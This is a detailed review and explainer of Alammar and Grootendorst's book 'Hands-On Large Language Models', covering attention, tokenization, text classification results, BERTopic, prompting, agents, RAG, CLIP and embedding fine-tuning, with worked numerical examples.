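# "Hands-On Large Language Models" by Jay Alammar and Maarten Grootendorst

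## The book, its authors and its account of how a language model works

*Hands-On Large Language Models: Language Understanding and Generation* is an illustrated introduction to language models for Python programmers. Language models are programs that learn from a large amount of text and then either continue a piece of text or turn it into numbers that other software can use. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Jay Alammar and Maarten Grootendorst wrote the book, and the computing publisher O'Reilly Media released it in September 2024. It has 428 pages, and O'Reilly rates it "beginner to intermediate".

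*Hands-On Large Language Models* has twelve chapters in three parts, according to the table of contents on O'Reilly's page for the book. Part I (chapters 1 to 3) explains how the models work. Part II (chapters 4 to 9) covers using ready-made models to sort and group texts, answer prompts, search documents and handle images. Part III (chapters 10 to 12) covers training models further.

Both authors already had a following for their illustrated explanations of machine learning. Alammar worked at Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, and had written "The Illustrated Transformer", a blog post that uses drawings to explain the neural network design behind most language models. Grootendorst worked at IKNL, the Dutch cancer organisation, and had written BERTopic, a free program that groups documents by subject. He has master's degrees in organisational psychology, clinical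 psychology and data science. Their next book, *An Illustrated Guide to AI Agents* (2026), lists Alammar as director and engineering fellow at Cohere and Grootendorst as lead clinical data scientist at IKNL.

### Pictures before equations

Alammar and Grootendorst write in the preface to *Hands-On Large Language Models* (2024) that their main goal is "to provide an intuition into the field of LLMs". They argue that new techniques arrive so fast that keeping up becomes frustrating, so they concentrate on fundamentals. In a newsletter announcing the book, Grootendorst explained that the drawings are meant to make a technique understandable, which matters more to him and Alammar than writing down its equations. He promised almost 300 custom-made images, or about seven for every ten pages, and Chapter 1 alone has 32.

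The book's drawings consistently use colours and icons to distinguish two kinds of model. Teal with a small vector icon marks a representation model, the authors' term for a model such as BERT that turns text into embeddings or labels but does not write text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or document, so that similar meanings lie close together. Pink with a small chat icon marks a generative model, such as GPT, which writes text one token (a word, part of a word or character) at a time. The colours are useful because a search system or a topic model can contain both kinds, and readers can quickly see which part does what.

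The book puts concepts before code, at least at first. At the start of chapter 3, "Looking Inside Large Language Models", Alammar and Grootendorst invite readers to skip the code on a first reading and return to it on a second.

### What counts as a large language model

In chapter 1 of *Hands-On Large Language Models* (O'Reilly), "An Introduction to Large Language Models", Alammar and Grootendorst use "large language model" more broadly than most people, who mean a big generative model. The two authors also include models that don't generate text and models that run on consumer hardware, some with fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts).

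To argue for this, they ask whether a model with all the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but a tenth of its size would still be "large". They also ask whether a model as big as GPT-4 that classifies text accurately but cannot write any would still be a "language model". They say that a strict definition excludes capable models, and that a model behaves the same whatever people call it. Size is also a poor criterion because a model considered large today could be considered small in the future.

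The point about size seems right. The rest is partly a matter of convenience, because much of the book is about small representation models and the wide definition lets the title cover them. Alammar and Grootendorst also never say how simple a model can be and still count as a large language model. The chapter presents bag-of-words, a simple way of counting words, as something that can help large language models, so presumably it is not one itself. They don't always follow their own usage either, since one sentence lists representation models among the "other models" that can empower LLMs. Readers should expect the narrower meaning in other books and in the news.

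### From counting words to attention

The history in chapter 1 starts with bag-of-words, which dates from around the 1950s and became popular around the 2000s. A program splits each text into words, lists every distinct word, and counts how often each one occurs in each text. With the vocabulary *I*, *love*, *llamas*, the sentence "I love llamas" becomes (1, 1, 1). The counts ignore order and meaning, so "the dog chased the llama" and "the llama chased the dog" get the same counts.

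Word2vec, introduced in 2013, was one of the first successful attempts to capture meaning. It gives every word in the vocabulary an embedding of, say, 50 random numbers. A small neural network then learns to predict whether two words are likely to be neighbours in a sentence, and training adjusts the numbers slightly after each mistake. Some pairs must be non-neighbours, because otherwise the network could answer yes every time and learn nothing. Chapter 2, "Tokens and Embeddings", discusses this "contrastive training". Words that tend to have the same neighbours end up with similar embeddings. In Alammar and Grootendorst's example, "baby" might score high on the properties "newborn" and "human", while "apple" scores low. Chapter 2 also applies the method to recommendation systems, using embeddings for songs instead of words.

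Word2vec gives each word a single, fixed embedding. Alammar and Grootendorst use the example of "bank", which has the same embedding whether the sentence is about money or a river. A model needs an embedding that depends on the surrounding words.

Recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, were a step towards this. In the chapter's example, one translates "I love llamas" into Dutch as "Ik hou van lama's". An encoder turns the English sentence into a single embedding, and a decoder uses that embedding to write the Dutch word by word. The design is autoregressive, like today's generative models, because the decoder also uses the words it has already written to produce each new one. Its weakness is that a single embedding has to hold the whole sentence, whatever its length. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention, a step in which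 the model weighs how relevant other tokens are to the one it is processing. With attention, the decoder receives a separate state for every input word. When it writes "lama's", it gives a high weight to "llamas" and a low one to "I".

Reading one word at a time still made training slow, because each step could start only after the previous one had finished. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer in "Attention is all you need". It removes this recurrence and uses only attention to relate words to one another, so it can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

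The original Transformer kept the encoder and decoder of earlier translation systems. Two of its 2018 descendants, BERT and GPT-1, each kept one half, and the teal and pink in the book's drawings come from this split. BERT is a stack of encoder blocks trained by masked language modeling, in which some tokens of a text are masked and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. A special classification token at the start of the input represents the whole text. GPT-1 is a stack of decoder blocks, in which a token can attend only to earlier positions, so the model has no access to the word it has to predict. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

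### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Older machine learning usually had one step, training a model for a task. Chapter 1 of *Hands-On Large Language Models* describes at least two for language models. The first, pretraining, takes most of the computation. The model is trained on a vast body of text solely to predict words, and in the process it learns grammar, context and patterns of language. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, or foundation model, which generally does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since they are a plausible continuation of the text.

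Fine-tuning is further training of this model on a narrower task, such as classifying reviews or following instructions. It needs far less data and computing power than pretraining, so people who cannot afford to pretrain a model can still adapt one. The term "pretrained model" can confuse readers, because the authors use it for every model that has gone through pretraining, including those that have since been fine-tuned.

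### One pass through Phi-3-mini

Chapter 3 follows a prompt through Phi-3-mini, a generative model from Microsoft with 3.8 billion parameters. Alammar and Grootendorst's short video course, *How Transformer LLMs Work* (2025), covers the same material with many of the same examples. The prompt in both is a request for an email apologising to Sarah for a tragic gardening mishap.

The tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. According to Shan's *Tokens and Embeddings*, a reader's notes on chapter 2, where it cuts depends on the method (byte pair encoding for GPT models, WordPiece for BERT), the vocabulary's size and special tokens, and the texts used to train the tokenizer. Most tokenizers work with subwords, so they can represent "bards" as "b" plus "ards" even if the vocabulary lacks the whole word. A bigger vocabulary means fewer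 tokens per text but more embeddings for the model to learn. BERT's vocabulary has almost 30,000 entries and GPT-4's about 100,000.

Next, the model looks up an embedding for each token number. Another reader's notes, *Looking Inside Large Language Models* (also the title of chapter 3), include a Python printout of Phi-3-mini's structure. The vocabulary has 32,064 tokens, each with a vector of 3,072 numbers, so the embedding table alone holds about 98 million of the model's parameters.

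The vectors then go through 32 Transformer blocks in sequence. Each block takes in one vector per token and returns a vector of the same length for each. A block has two parts, a feedforward network and attention, and Alammar gives an example of each in the lesson *the transformer block*. The feedforward network would let a model continue "The Shawshank" with "Redemption", because the one so often follows the other in the training text. Attention would help with "the dog chased the llama because it", where the model has to mix some information about the llama (or the dog) into its vector for "it". These are teaching examples, and the lesson doesn't check them by examining a model. Alammar calls the feedforward account a reasonable first approach and says only that the knowledge is "presumably" in those layers.

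After the last block, a final layer called the language modeling head turns the vector of the last token into 32,064 scores, one for each possible next token. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. In the book's drawing for the gardening email, "Dear" gets 40% and "Title" 13%. These percentages are probably only illustrative, because *Looking Inside Large Language Models* shows the output of the actual code, and there the email begins with "Subject".

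A decoding method then picks one token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time. With the prompt "The capital of France is", it gives "Paris". According to Shan's notes on chapter 3, *Looking Inside Large Language Models*, greedy decoding usually does not produce the best text. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 40% is chosen about four times in ten. With either method, the software adds the chosen token to the end of the prompt and runs the model again, until the text is complete or reaches a limit. The version of Phi-3-mini used in the book can handle 4,096 tokens at a time.

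### The formula behind the drawings

In the lesson *self attention*, Alammar explains attention as two operations, scoring relevance and then combining information. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices that it learned in training, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the token that is looking for context. Comparing it with the keys of the other tokens shows how relevant each of them is, and their values carry the information to pass on. For the arithmetic, Alammar refers viewers to another course. Vaswani and colleagues wrote it in one line:

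softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values. QKᵀ multiplies every query with every key, number by number, and adds up the products, so that each pair of tokens gets one score. The letter d is the length of a key. Softmax turns each token's row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives the weighted sum of the values. *Lecture Transformer Architecture* (2026), a set of teaching slides, takes the calculation through the same steps and prints one of Alammar's drawings next to it. (The slides write d_model, the full width of the model, for d. That is correct if the whole vector serves as a single key.)

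In an example with three tokens, the last token's scores for all three are 4, 2 and 0, and each key has four numbers. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the new vector is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33), most of which comes from the first token.

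Longer keys tend to produce larger scores, and dividing by √d offsets that. Without the division, the scores of 4, 2 and 0 in the same example would give weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and most of the result would come from one token.

A block does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Each head has its own matrices, so it can capture a different relation between tokens. In a generative model, a mask also removes the scores for later tokens before the softmax.

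That mask makes caching possible. An earlier token never attends to a later one, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The software can therefore store them and calculate only the newest token at each step. With a prompt of 20 tokens, writing 100 more means processing 6,950 tokens without the cache and 119 with it. *Looking Inside Large Language Models* reports that the chapter's code took 21.8 seconds to generate 100 tokens without the cache and 4.5 seconds with it. That is nearly five times faster, but a much smaller gain than the token counts suggest, most likely because a graphics processor handles many tokens at once. In the lesson *architectural overview*, Alammar adds that engineers therefore measure the wait for the first token, when the model has to process the whole prompt, separately from the time per token after that.

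### Later improvements, and what a reader can do with them

The rest of chapter 3 covers changes to the Transformer since 2017, most of which save time or memory. Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention limits some layers to a window of recent tokens or to a fixed pattern of positions. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache but can reduce quality. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads shares one set. FlashAttention keeps the same formula but changes how data moves between a graphics processor's fast and slow memory.

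Newer models also change the block itself. They normalise the vectors (bring them to a similar scale) before each part of the block, whereas the original Transformer did so afterwards. The formula above takes no account of position, so the original added position information to the embeddings at the start. Newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which turn each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score for two tokens then depends on the difference between their angles, and hence on how far apart they are.

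Alammar ends the lesson *self attention* with the table of settings from Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models, as a sort of test. The 8-billion-parameter version has 32 blocks, vectors of about 4,000 numbers, feedforward networks about 14,000 units wide, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. A reader who has worked through Part I can explain each entry and work out that sharing keys and values cuts the cache to a quarter of the size it would otherwise be.

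The table describes how a model is built. It doesn't show what the trained weights have learned, since two models with identical settings but different training data could behave quite differently. Looking at the learned numbers directly wouldn't help much either. The "newborn" score for "baby" was a deliberate simplification, and Alammar and Grootendorst say in O'Reilly's chapter 1 that the properties in real embeddings "seldom relate to a single entity or humanly identifiable concept". Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the weights encode, and the book's table of contents lists no section on it.

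## What the book teaches about using existing models

Chapter 4 of *Hands-On Large Language Models*, available online from O'Reilly as *Text Classification*, opens Part II. It gives the book's best comparison of ready-made models because Alammar and Grootendorst test five methods on the same task, deciding whether a short film review from the website Rotten Tomatoes is positive or negative. They keep 8,530 reviews for methods that need training and test every method on another 1,066, half of them positive.

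### Five classifiers, one test

| Method | Labelled reviews used for training | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment model trained on tweets | 0 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 8,530 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings compared with label descriptions | 0 | 0.78 |
| Flan-T5, smallest version | 0 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0.91 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. For positive reviews, precision is the share of reviews labelled positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of positive reviews that the model finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The tweet model has a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.72 on positive reviews, so its F1 score is 0.78. Its F1 score on negative reviews is 0.81, and the average of the two is about 0.80.

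Alammar and Grootendorst say they use the weighted average of the F1 scores so that each class counts equally, but the weighted average counts each class in proportion to its size. The plain average (called "macro" in the code's output) treats classes equally. If a classifier scored 0.90 on 900 positive reviews and 0.50 on 100 negative ones, the weighted average would be 0.86 and the plain average 0.70. The mistake doesn't affect the result of the film test, where each class has 533 reviews, but it could mislead a reader who reuses the code on unbalanced data.

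The tweet model is a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge sentiment. It gives each text a negative, a neutral and a positive score, and the book's code ignores the neutral score and takes the higher of the other two. Alammar and Grootendorst consider 0.80 great for a model not trained specifically on film reviews.

For the logistic regression, an embedding model turns each review into 768 numbers. The regression learns a weight for each number, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−z). A total of 0 means a 50% chance that the review is positive, and a total of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts only the weights and the constant, not the embedding model, so an ordinary processor can handle it.

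The label-description method uses the same embedding model but no labelled reviews. It embeds the phrases "A negative review" and "A positive review" and gives each film review the label whose embedding is closer. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of two embeddings' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the embeddings' lengths. Since both methods start from the same embeddings, the rise from 0.78 without labels to 0.85 with them is roughly the improvement due to the 8,530 labels.

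Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 classify reviews by generating text. Flan-T5, a Google model, keeps both the encoder and the decoder of the original Transformer and was fine-tuned on more than a thousand tasks phrased as instructions. The authors put the question "Is the following sentence positive or negative?" before each review. Their code counts the answer "negative" as negative and anything else as positive, so it would count a nonsensical answer as positive. They ask GPT-3.5 to return only 1 or 0. Running the whole test set through GPT-3.5 cost 3 cents, or about 35,000 reviews per dollar.

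GPT-3.5 has the best score, but Alammar and Grootendorst warn that the score is hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model's training data included these reviews. Though they don't mention it, the same concern applies to Flan-T5, because judging film reviews is a common task in collections like the one used to fine-tune it.

Small differences in the table don't mean much either. With 1,066 reviews, chance can easily move a score of 0.85 up or down by 0.02, so the test can't show whether logistic regression or Flan-T5 is better. Alammar and Grootendorst also recommend comparing the models with an older baseline, logistic regression on weighted word counts, but they don't report its score, so readers can't tell how much the language models add.

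### When a few dozen labels are enough

Most people do not have 8,530 labelled examples. In *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper from May 2025, Buckmann and Hill tested a similar method with far fewer. Their 17 tasks included spotting spam comments, ironic tweets and clickbait headlines.

The main difference from the book is that their embeddings come from a generative model. They place each text in a prompt that states the task, for instance by asking whether a tweet is ironic, and run it through a compressed version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They then train a logistic regression on the 4,096 numbers that the model computes just before its final layer scores the possible next tokens, rather than using the model's written answer. The regression penalizes large weights because, with so many numbers and so few examples, it could otherwise fit coincidental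 patterns.

With 100 labelled examples per task, the regression averaged 0.80 accuracy, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4, which received no examples, and 0.62 for Llama 2's own written answers. As the number of examples grew, the regression overtook GPT-4 on 13 of the 17 tasks. So Llama 2's internal numbers contained information missing from its written answers. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) found the same pattern when estimating county and company statistics, such as unemployment and total assets.

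One of the 17 tasks allows a rough comparison with the book. In an earlier version of the paper, *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, Buckmann and Hill (2024) said their film reviews came from a Rotten Tomatoes set of 10,662 sentences, the same size and origin as the book's. On a sample of 2,000 of them, the regression scored 0.85 with 10 labelled reviews, 0.90 with 100 and 0.91 with 250, while GPT-4 scored 0.92. But Llama 2's written answers already scored 0.89, so the regression had little room to improve on them. When Buckmann and Hill instead used two dedicated embedding models, which are closer to the book's method, the scores with 100 labels were only 0.82 and 0.75. The book's choice of embeddings probably limits its score more than its use of logistic regression does.

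Buckmann and Hill also argue that these labels require no extra work, because anyone who relies on GPT-4 for something important has to check it on labelled examples anyway. If GPT-4 gets 75% of 100 examples right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is 18 points wide, and with 250 examples it is 11 points wide. The same examples can be used to train a regression, and in most of the tasks 60 to 75 examples per class were enough to beat GPT-4.

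The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because it learned from examples and GPT-4 got none. GPT-4 also scored higher on the most complex task, judging the policy stance of Federal Reserve statements, by 0.67 to 0.63. The experiments date from late 2023, so they are weak evidence of how the method compares with the best models of 2026. But a local model still keeps the texts private, and no supplier can change or withdraw it.

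### Finding topics without labels

Chapter 5 covers topic modeling, which groups unlabeled documents by subject and describes each group in words. The chapter mainly uses BERTopic, a tool Grootendorst created, to analyze 44,949 abstracts of language-processing papers from arXiv, an online archive. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) explains the method, and *Hands-On LLMs* (Johl, 2025) describes what happened when a reader ran the chapter's code.

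An embedding model first turns each abstract into 384 numbers. UMAP, a method designed to keep similar items close together, then reduces these to 5. This loses some information but makes grouping easier. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour tends to be almost as far away as its most distant one, so distances are a poor guide to which documents belong together.

Next, the clustering method HDBSCAN finds dense regions among the points. It sets the number of clusters automatically and leaves out isolated documents. With a minimum cluster size of 50, Johl got 150 topics. The largest was speech recognition, with 2,224 abstracts, while 13,779 abstracts, or 31%, had no topic. Leaving them out keeps unrelated papers from blurring the topics, but someone who needs a subject for every document would have to handle them separately.

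The last step is to find words that describe each cluster. BERTopic joins all the documents in a cluster into one long text and gives each word a weight:

W = tf(t,c) × log(1 + A / tf(t))

Here tf(t,c) is the number of times word t occurs in cluster c, tf(t) is its count across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Grootendorst calls this c-TF-IDF. It adapts TF-IDF, an older formula that measures how important a word is to a single document.

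Suppose A is 1,000. If "phoneme" occurs 20 times in a cluster and 50 times overall, its weight is 20 × log(1 + 1,000/50) = 20 × log 21, or about 61 (using natural logarithms). If "method" occurs 30 times in the cluster but 2,000 times overall, its weight is 30 × log 1.5, or about 12. "Phoneme" is a better indication of the cluster's subject, even though "method" occurs more often in the cluster.

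The formula reduces the weight of common words without removing them. In Johl's run, "and" was still the ninth most important word of the medical topic. BERTopic can therefore reorder the keywords, for example by choosing words that differ from one another. This changed the translation topic from "translation, nmt, machine, neural" to "translation, nmt, neural, bleu", where NMT stands for neural machine translation and BLEU measures translation quality.

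A generative model can also name the topics. It receives each topic's keywords and a few typical documents, and runs only once per topic, so naming them takes 151 calls instead of almost 45,000. The smallest Flan-T5 gave Johl some good names, such as "Question answering" and "Abstractive summarization", but it called five of the first ten topics "Science/Tech", including those on hate speech and gender bias. Johl expects a more capable model would have done better. The grouping doesn't depend on this model, so a user can switch to another without clustering the documents again.

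Grootendorst compared BERTopic with four other topic models on newsgroup posts, BBC articles and Donald Trump's tweets. One measure was coherence, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high if a topic's words tend to occur together. BERTopic had the best score on the tweets, 0.066 against 0.009 for the next best. On the posts and the articles it scored 0.166 and 0.167, just behind a version of Top2Vec (0.192 and 0.171) and far ahead of LDA, the classic method (0.058 and 0.014). CTM repeated fewer words across topics than BERTopic on all three sets.

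The program's own author reported these results, and he openly acknowledges their limits. He calls such measures only an indication, because people judge topics differently, and cites research suggesting that coherence may not match human judgement for newer topic models. He also notes that BERTopic assigns each document to a single topic, although many documents have several. Another weakness he names is that the topic descriptions come from plain word counts, even though the embeddings take context into account, so several keywords may mean nearly the same thing. BERTopic remains in use, and Gardos (2026) includes it in a university lecture on language processing for autumn 2026.

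### Prompts, chains and agents

Prompting and agents have changed more since 2024 than anything else in Part II. Chapter 6, "Prompt Engineering", covers how to phrase a request to a generative model. O'Reilly's table of contents lists chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Suppose a ticket costs €12, children pay half, and two adults and three children want to travel. A model that has to answer immediately must reach €42 without writing any steps. If it first writes that the adults pay €24 and the children €18, those numbers become part of the text, and it can use them to produce the total.

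In 2024 users often had to ask a model to work through a problem step by step. AI companies have since trained models to do this before answering, so users rarely need to ask now. Manning's *Prompt engineering* describes the field as broadening into "context engineering", which means managing everything in the model's input, not just the wording of the request.

Chapter 6 also covers constrained sampling, which would have made the GPT-3.5 code in chapter 4 more reliable. That code prompts the model for a 1 or a 0 and fails if the model replies with a sentence. With constrained sampling, the software rules out any token that would break a given format before choosing the next one. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 50%, "negative" 20% and all other tokens 30%, and the format allows only the two labels, their probabilities become 71% and 29%. This guarantees the form of the answer,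 but the answer can still be wrong. The *GBNF Guide* for llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, explains how to write such formats, which are called grammars. The program can also generate a grammar from a description of the JSON data a developer wants.

Chapter 7 adds software around the model. In the German edition, *Praxisbuch Large Language Models*, Alammar and Grootendorst (2025) introduce the chapter as continuing the same approach of getting better results without fine-tuning. A chain passes the output of one prompt to the next. For example, a program could ask for a story's title and then for a plot that fits it.

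A model retains nothing between calls, so the software has to provide memory by sending the earlier conversation again each time. It can send the whole conversation, only the last few exchanges, or a summary written by a model. Sending everything loses nothing but eventually exceeds the number of tokens the model can handle. A summary saves space but loses any detail it leaves out.

In an agent, the model decides what to do next. The chapter uses a method called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". For example, to find out how many more people live in one city than in another, the model writes that it needs the first city's population and requests a search. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model next requests a search for the second population, then a calculation of the difference, and finally answers. Because the model only writes text and the software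 runs the tools, the developer decides which tools it can use.

Agents still use this loop in 2026, but models now learn to use tools during training and call them in a standard format, so developers rarely have to write ReAct prompts themselves. Agents also take on much longer tasks, with many more steps where something can go wrong.

### Searching by meaning

Chapter 8 covers search, one of the first uses of language models that companies adopted widely. In O'Reilly's preview of the chapter, Alammar and Grootendorst say that Google added BERT to its search engine within months of the paper that introduced the model. Shan's notes on the same material, *Semantic Search and Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, describe the main methods.

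Dense retrieval embeds every passage in a collection in advance. When a user enters a query, the system embeds the query and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest. This can find a passage that shares no words with the query. But some passage is always the closest, even if none contains the answer, so the system may need to reject passages beyond a maximum distance. Dense retrieval can also miss an exact phrase, so Shan recommends combining it with keyword search. Long documents need to be split because a single embedding cannot represent every detail of an article.

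Reranking improves the order of the results. A model reads the query together with each passage and gives the pair a relevance score. It can consider how particular words in the two relate, which is impossible when the system has embedded them separately. Reranking is much slower than comparing embeddings because the model has to run once for every pair. A search over a million passages might therefore use embeddings to find the best 100 and rerank only those.

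Shan's notes use average precision to measure the quality of a ranking. If the relevant results are in places 1, 3 and 4, the precision at those places is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average is 0.81. If the same three results were in places 1, 2 and 3, the average would be 1.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a generative model the passages found by a search, along with the question. Alammar and Grootendorst present it as a leading way to reduce hallucinations, the confident but false statements models sometimes make. It also lets a model answer from documents newer than its training data. RAG doesn't eliminate hallucinations, because the search may miss the right passage or the model may misstate the passage's contents. *Semantic Search and Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* includes two measures that check for this: the share of the answer's factual statements that its citations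 fully support, and the share of citations that support the statement they belong to.

Embedding, searching and reranking still work much as they did in 2024, but the model now commonly decides what to look up and where, an approach Shan's notes already list as "agentic RAG". A basic RAG system searches once and passes on the results. That isn't enough to find out which large manufacturers make electric cars, which takes one search for the manufacturers and another for each company.

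### Adding images

Chapter 9 extends embeddings to pictures with CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Both were trained on pairs of images and captions so that the embeddings of matching pairs moved closer together and those of mismatched pairs moved apart. A program can then classify a photo without labeled examples, as chapter 4 does with reviews, by embedding "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choosing the one closer to the photo's embedding.

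CLIP can compare a picture with a text but can't write about the picture. BLIP-2, the chapter's other main model, connects an existing image network to an existing language model. Training leaves both unchanged and adjusts only a small Transformer between them and a layer that converts its output into vectors the language model can process like token embeddings. This takes much less computation than training a combined model from scratch. The chapter uses BLIP-2 to write captions and to answer questions about a picture in a conversation.

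The field was already moving quickly when the book came out. In autumn 2024, Sebastian Raschka's article *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* reviewed roughly a dozen papers and models from the preceding weeks, including Meta's first Llama models that accept images. By 2026 the leading general-purpose models routinely accept images, so most developers who want a caption no longer need a separate model like BLIP-2. CLIP-style embeddings are still useful for searching large picture collections, where running a generative model on every image would cost too much.

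## Fine-tuning, preference tuning and responsible use

Part III explains how to create embedding models (chapter 10), adapt BERT to classify text (chapter 11), and turn a base model into one that follows instructions (chapter 12). In the German edition, Alammar and Grootendorst open chapter 10 by saying that the practical importance of embedding models is hard to overstate, since they can be used for classification, search and chatbot memory.

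### Training embeddings by contrast

Comparing 10,000 sentences with one another would take 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or 49,995,000, runs if BERT read both sentences of each pair together, as a reranker does. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), the paper behind the chapter's main method, describes a design that needs less computation, using two copies of BERT with identical weights. Each copy reads one sentence, and averaging its output vectors gives a single embedding. This takes only 10,000 runs for the 10,000 sentences, whose embeddings can then be compared as lists of numbers.

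The model still has to learn which sentences belong together. Contrastive training teaches this by pulling matching pairs closer and pushing the others apart, as it does with CLIP's images and captions. The chapter gives the example that a tail, a nose and four legs don't identify a dog, because cats have them too, so it helps to ask why an animal is a dog and not a cat.

The training data are 50,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, a collection whose labels record whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Alammar and Grootendorst train the same BERT model on them with three different loss functions. (A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is, and training tries to reduce it.)

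Softmax loss treats the task as classification. *DefSent* (2021), a later paper on sentence embeddings, explains that Sentence-BERT joins the two embeddings u and v with their difference |u − v| and passes the result to a layer that predicts the label. Cosine similarity loss drops that layer and sets a target similarity of 1 if the second sentence follows from the first and 0 otherwise. A matching pair with a similarity of 0.6 therefore has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

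Multiple negatives ranking (MNR) loss uses the matching pairs to train the model to pick each sentence's partner out of a group. The wrong candidates come from the other pairs in the same training batch, so nobody has to write them. Suppose the right partner has a similarity of 0.8 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. Dividing these by a small constant, say 0.05, gives 16, 14 and 10. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, and the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13.

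The choice of loss makes a large difference. *Hands-On LLM*, R's notes on the book, lists scores of 0.59 for softmax loss, 0.72 for cosine similarity loss and 0.80 for MNR loss. R calls these scores accuracy, but the program output in *Hands On Large Language Model*, another reader's notes, shows that the first is a correlation between the model's similarities and people's ratings of the same sentence pairs. A score of 0.59 therefore does not mean that 59% of the answers were right, and a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Softmax loss probably does worst because it does not directly train the model to give similar sentences a high cosine similarity, which is what the test measures.

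Starting from MiniLM, a model that already produces sentence embeddings, raises the score to 0.85. MiniLM would have scored well without the chapter's training, so that figure alone doesn't show how much the training contributed.

Randomly chosen wrong answers are often too easy to rule out. For the question "When did the Titanic sink?", a model learns little from a sentence about pasta. A sentence giving the date of the ship's launch is more useful because the model has to distinguish a related answer from a correct one. According to R's notes, people often have to label these "hard negatives" by hand or use a generative model to find them.

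The chapter also covers training with few or no labels. In Augmented SBERT, a slower model that reads both sentences together trains on 10,000 labelled pairs and then labels 40,000 more. The embedding model trains on all 50,000, including any systematic mistakes the slower model made. TSDAE needs no labels. It deletes words from a sentence, compresses the remainder into one embedding and trains the model to rebuild the original from it. In the book's example, "Grim faces and hardened jaws are not people-friendly" becomes "Grim jaws are." Those three words aren't enough to recover the full sentence, but attempting this over many sentences pushes the model to store as much meaning as it can in the embedding.

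### Fine-tuning BERT as a classifier

Chapter 11 returns to the Rotten Tomatoes reviews from chapter 4, where the embedding model was frozen and only a logistic regression was trained on the labels. This time, BERT and a new classification layer on top of it are trained together. *Hands-On Large Language Models* reports an F1 score of 0.85 when all of BERT is trained and 0.63 when only the new layer is. It also reports a score of 0.80, apparently from a run that trained the last two of BERT's 12 blocks and froze the rest.

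The best of these scores only equals chapter 4's logistic regression, which used frozen embeddings. Freezing works well if earlier training has already produced useful sentence embeddings, but plain BERT has had no such training. The 0.63 may also be unfairly low, because the new layer starts with random weights and gets one pass through the data, at a learning rate suited to small corrections to a trained network.

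The chapter's code scores each variant on the test reviews. Readers choosing how many blocks to freeze should instead use the 1,066 separate validation reviews, because the best of several test scores is partly due to luck.

For tasks with very few labels, the chapter covers SetFit, which Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*. SetFit pairs up labelled texts, treating pairs from the same class as similar and pairs from different classes as dissimilar. It fine-tunes an embedding model on these pairs with contrastive learning, then trains a classifier on the new embeddings. *Contrast Is All You Need* (2023) gives the number of possible pairs from K examples as K(K − 1)/2. The book uses 16 reviews per class, so its 32 reviews yield 496 pairs, including 240 from the same class and 256 from different classes.

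The pairs add no information beyond the 32 labelled reviews, so if those reviews are unusual, the pairs will be too. SetFit can work with so few labels because its embedding model has already been trained to represent the meaning of sentences. According to *Few-shot Multimodal Multitask Multilingual Learning* (2023), eight examples per class were enough for SetFit to compete with a large RoBERTa model trained on 3,000 customer reviews. But sentiment is a favourable case, since Chapter 4's embeddings scored 0.78 on film reviews with no labels at all. A company's internal complaint categories would probably need more examples.

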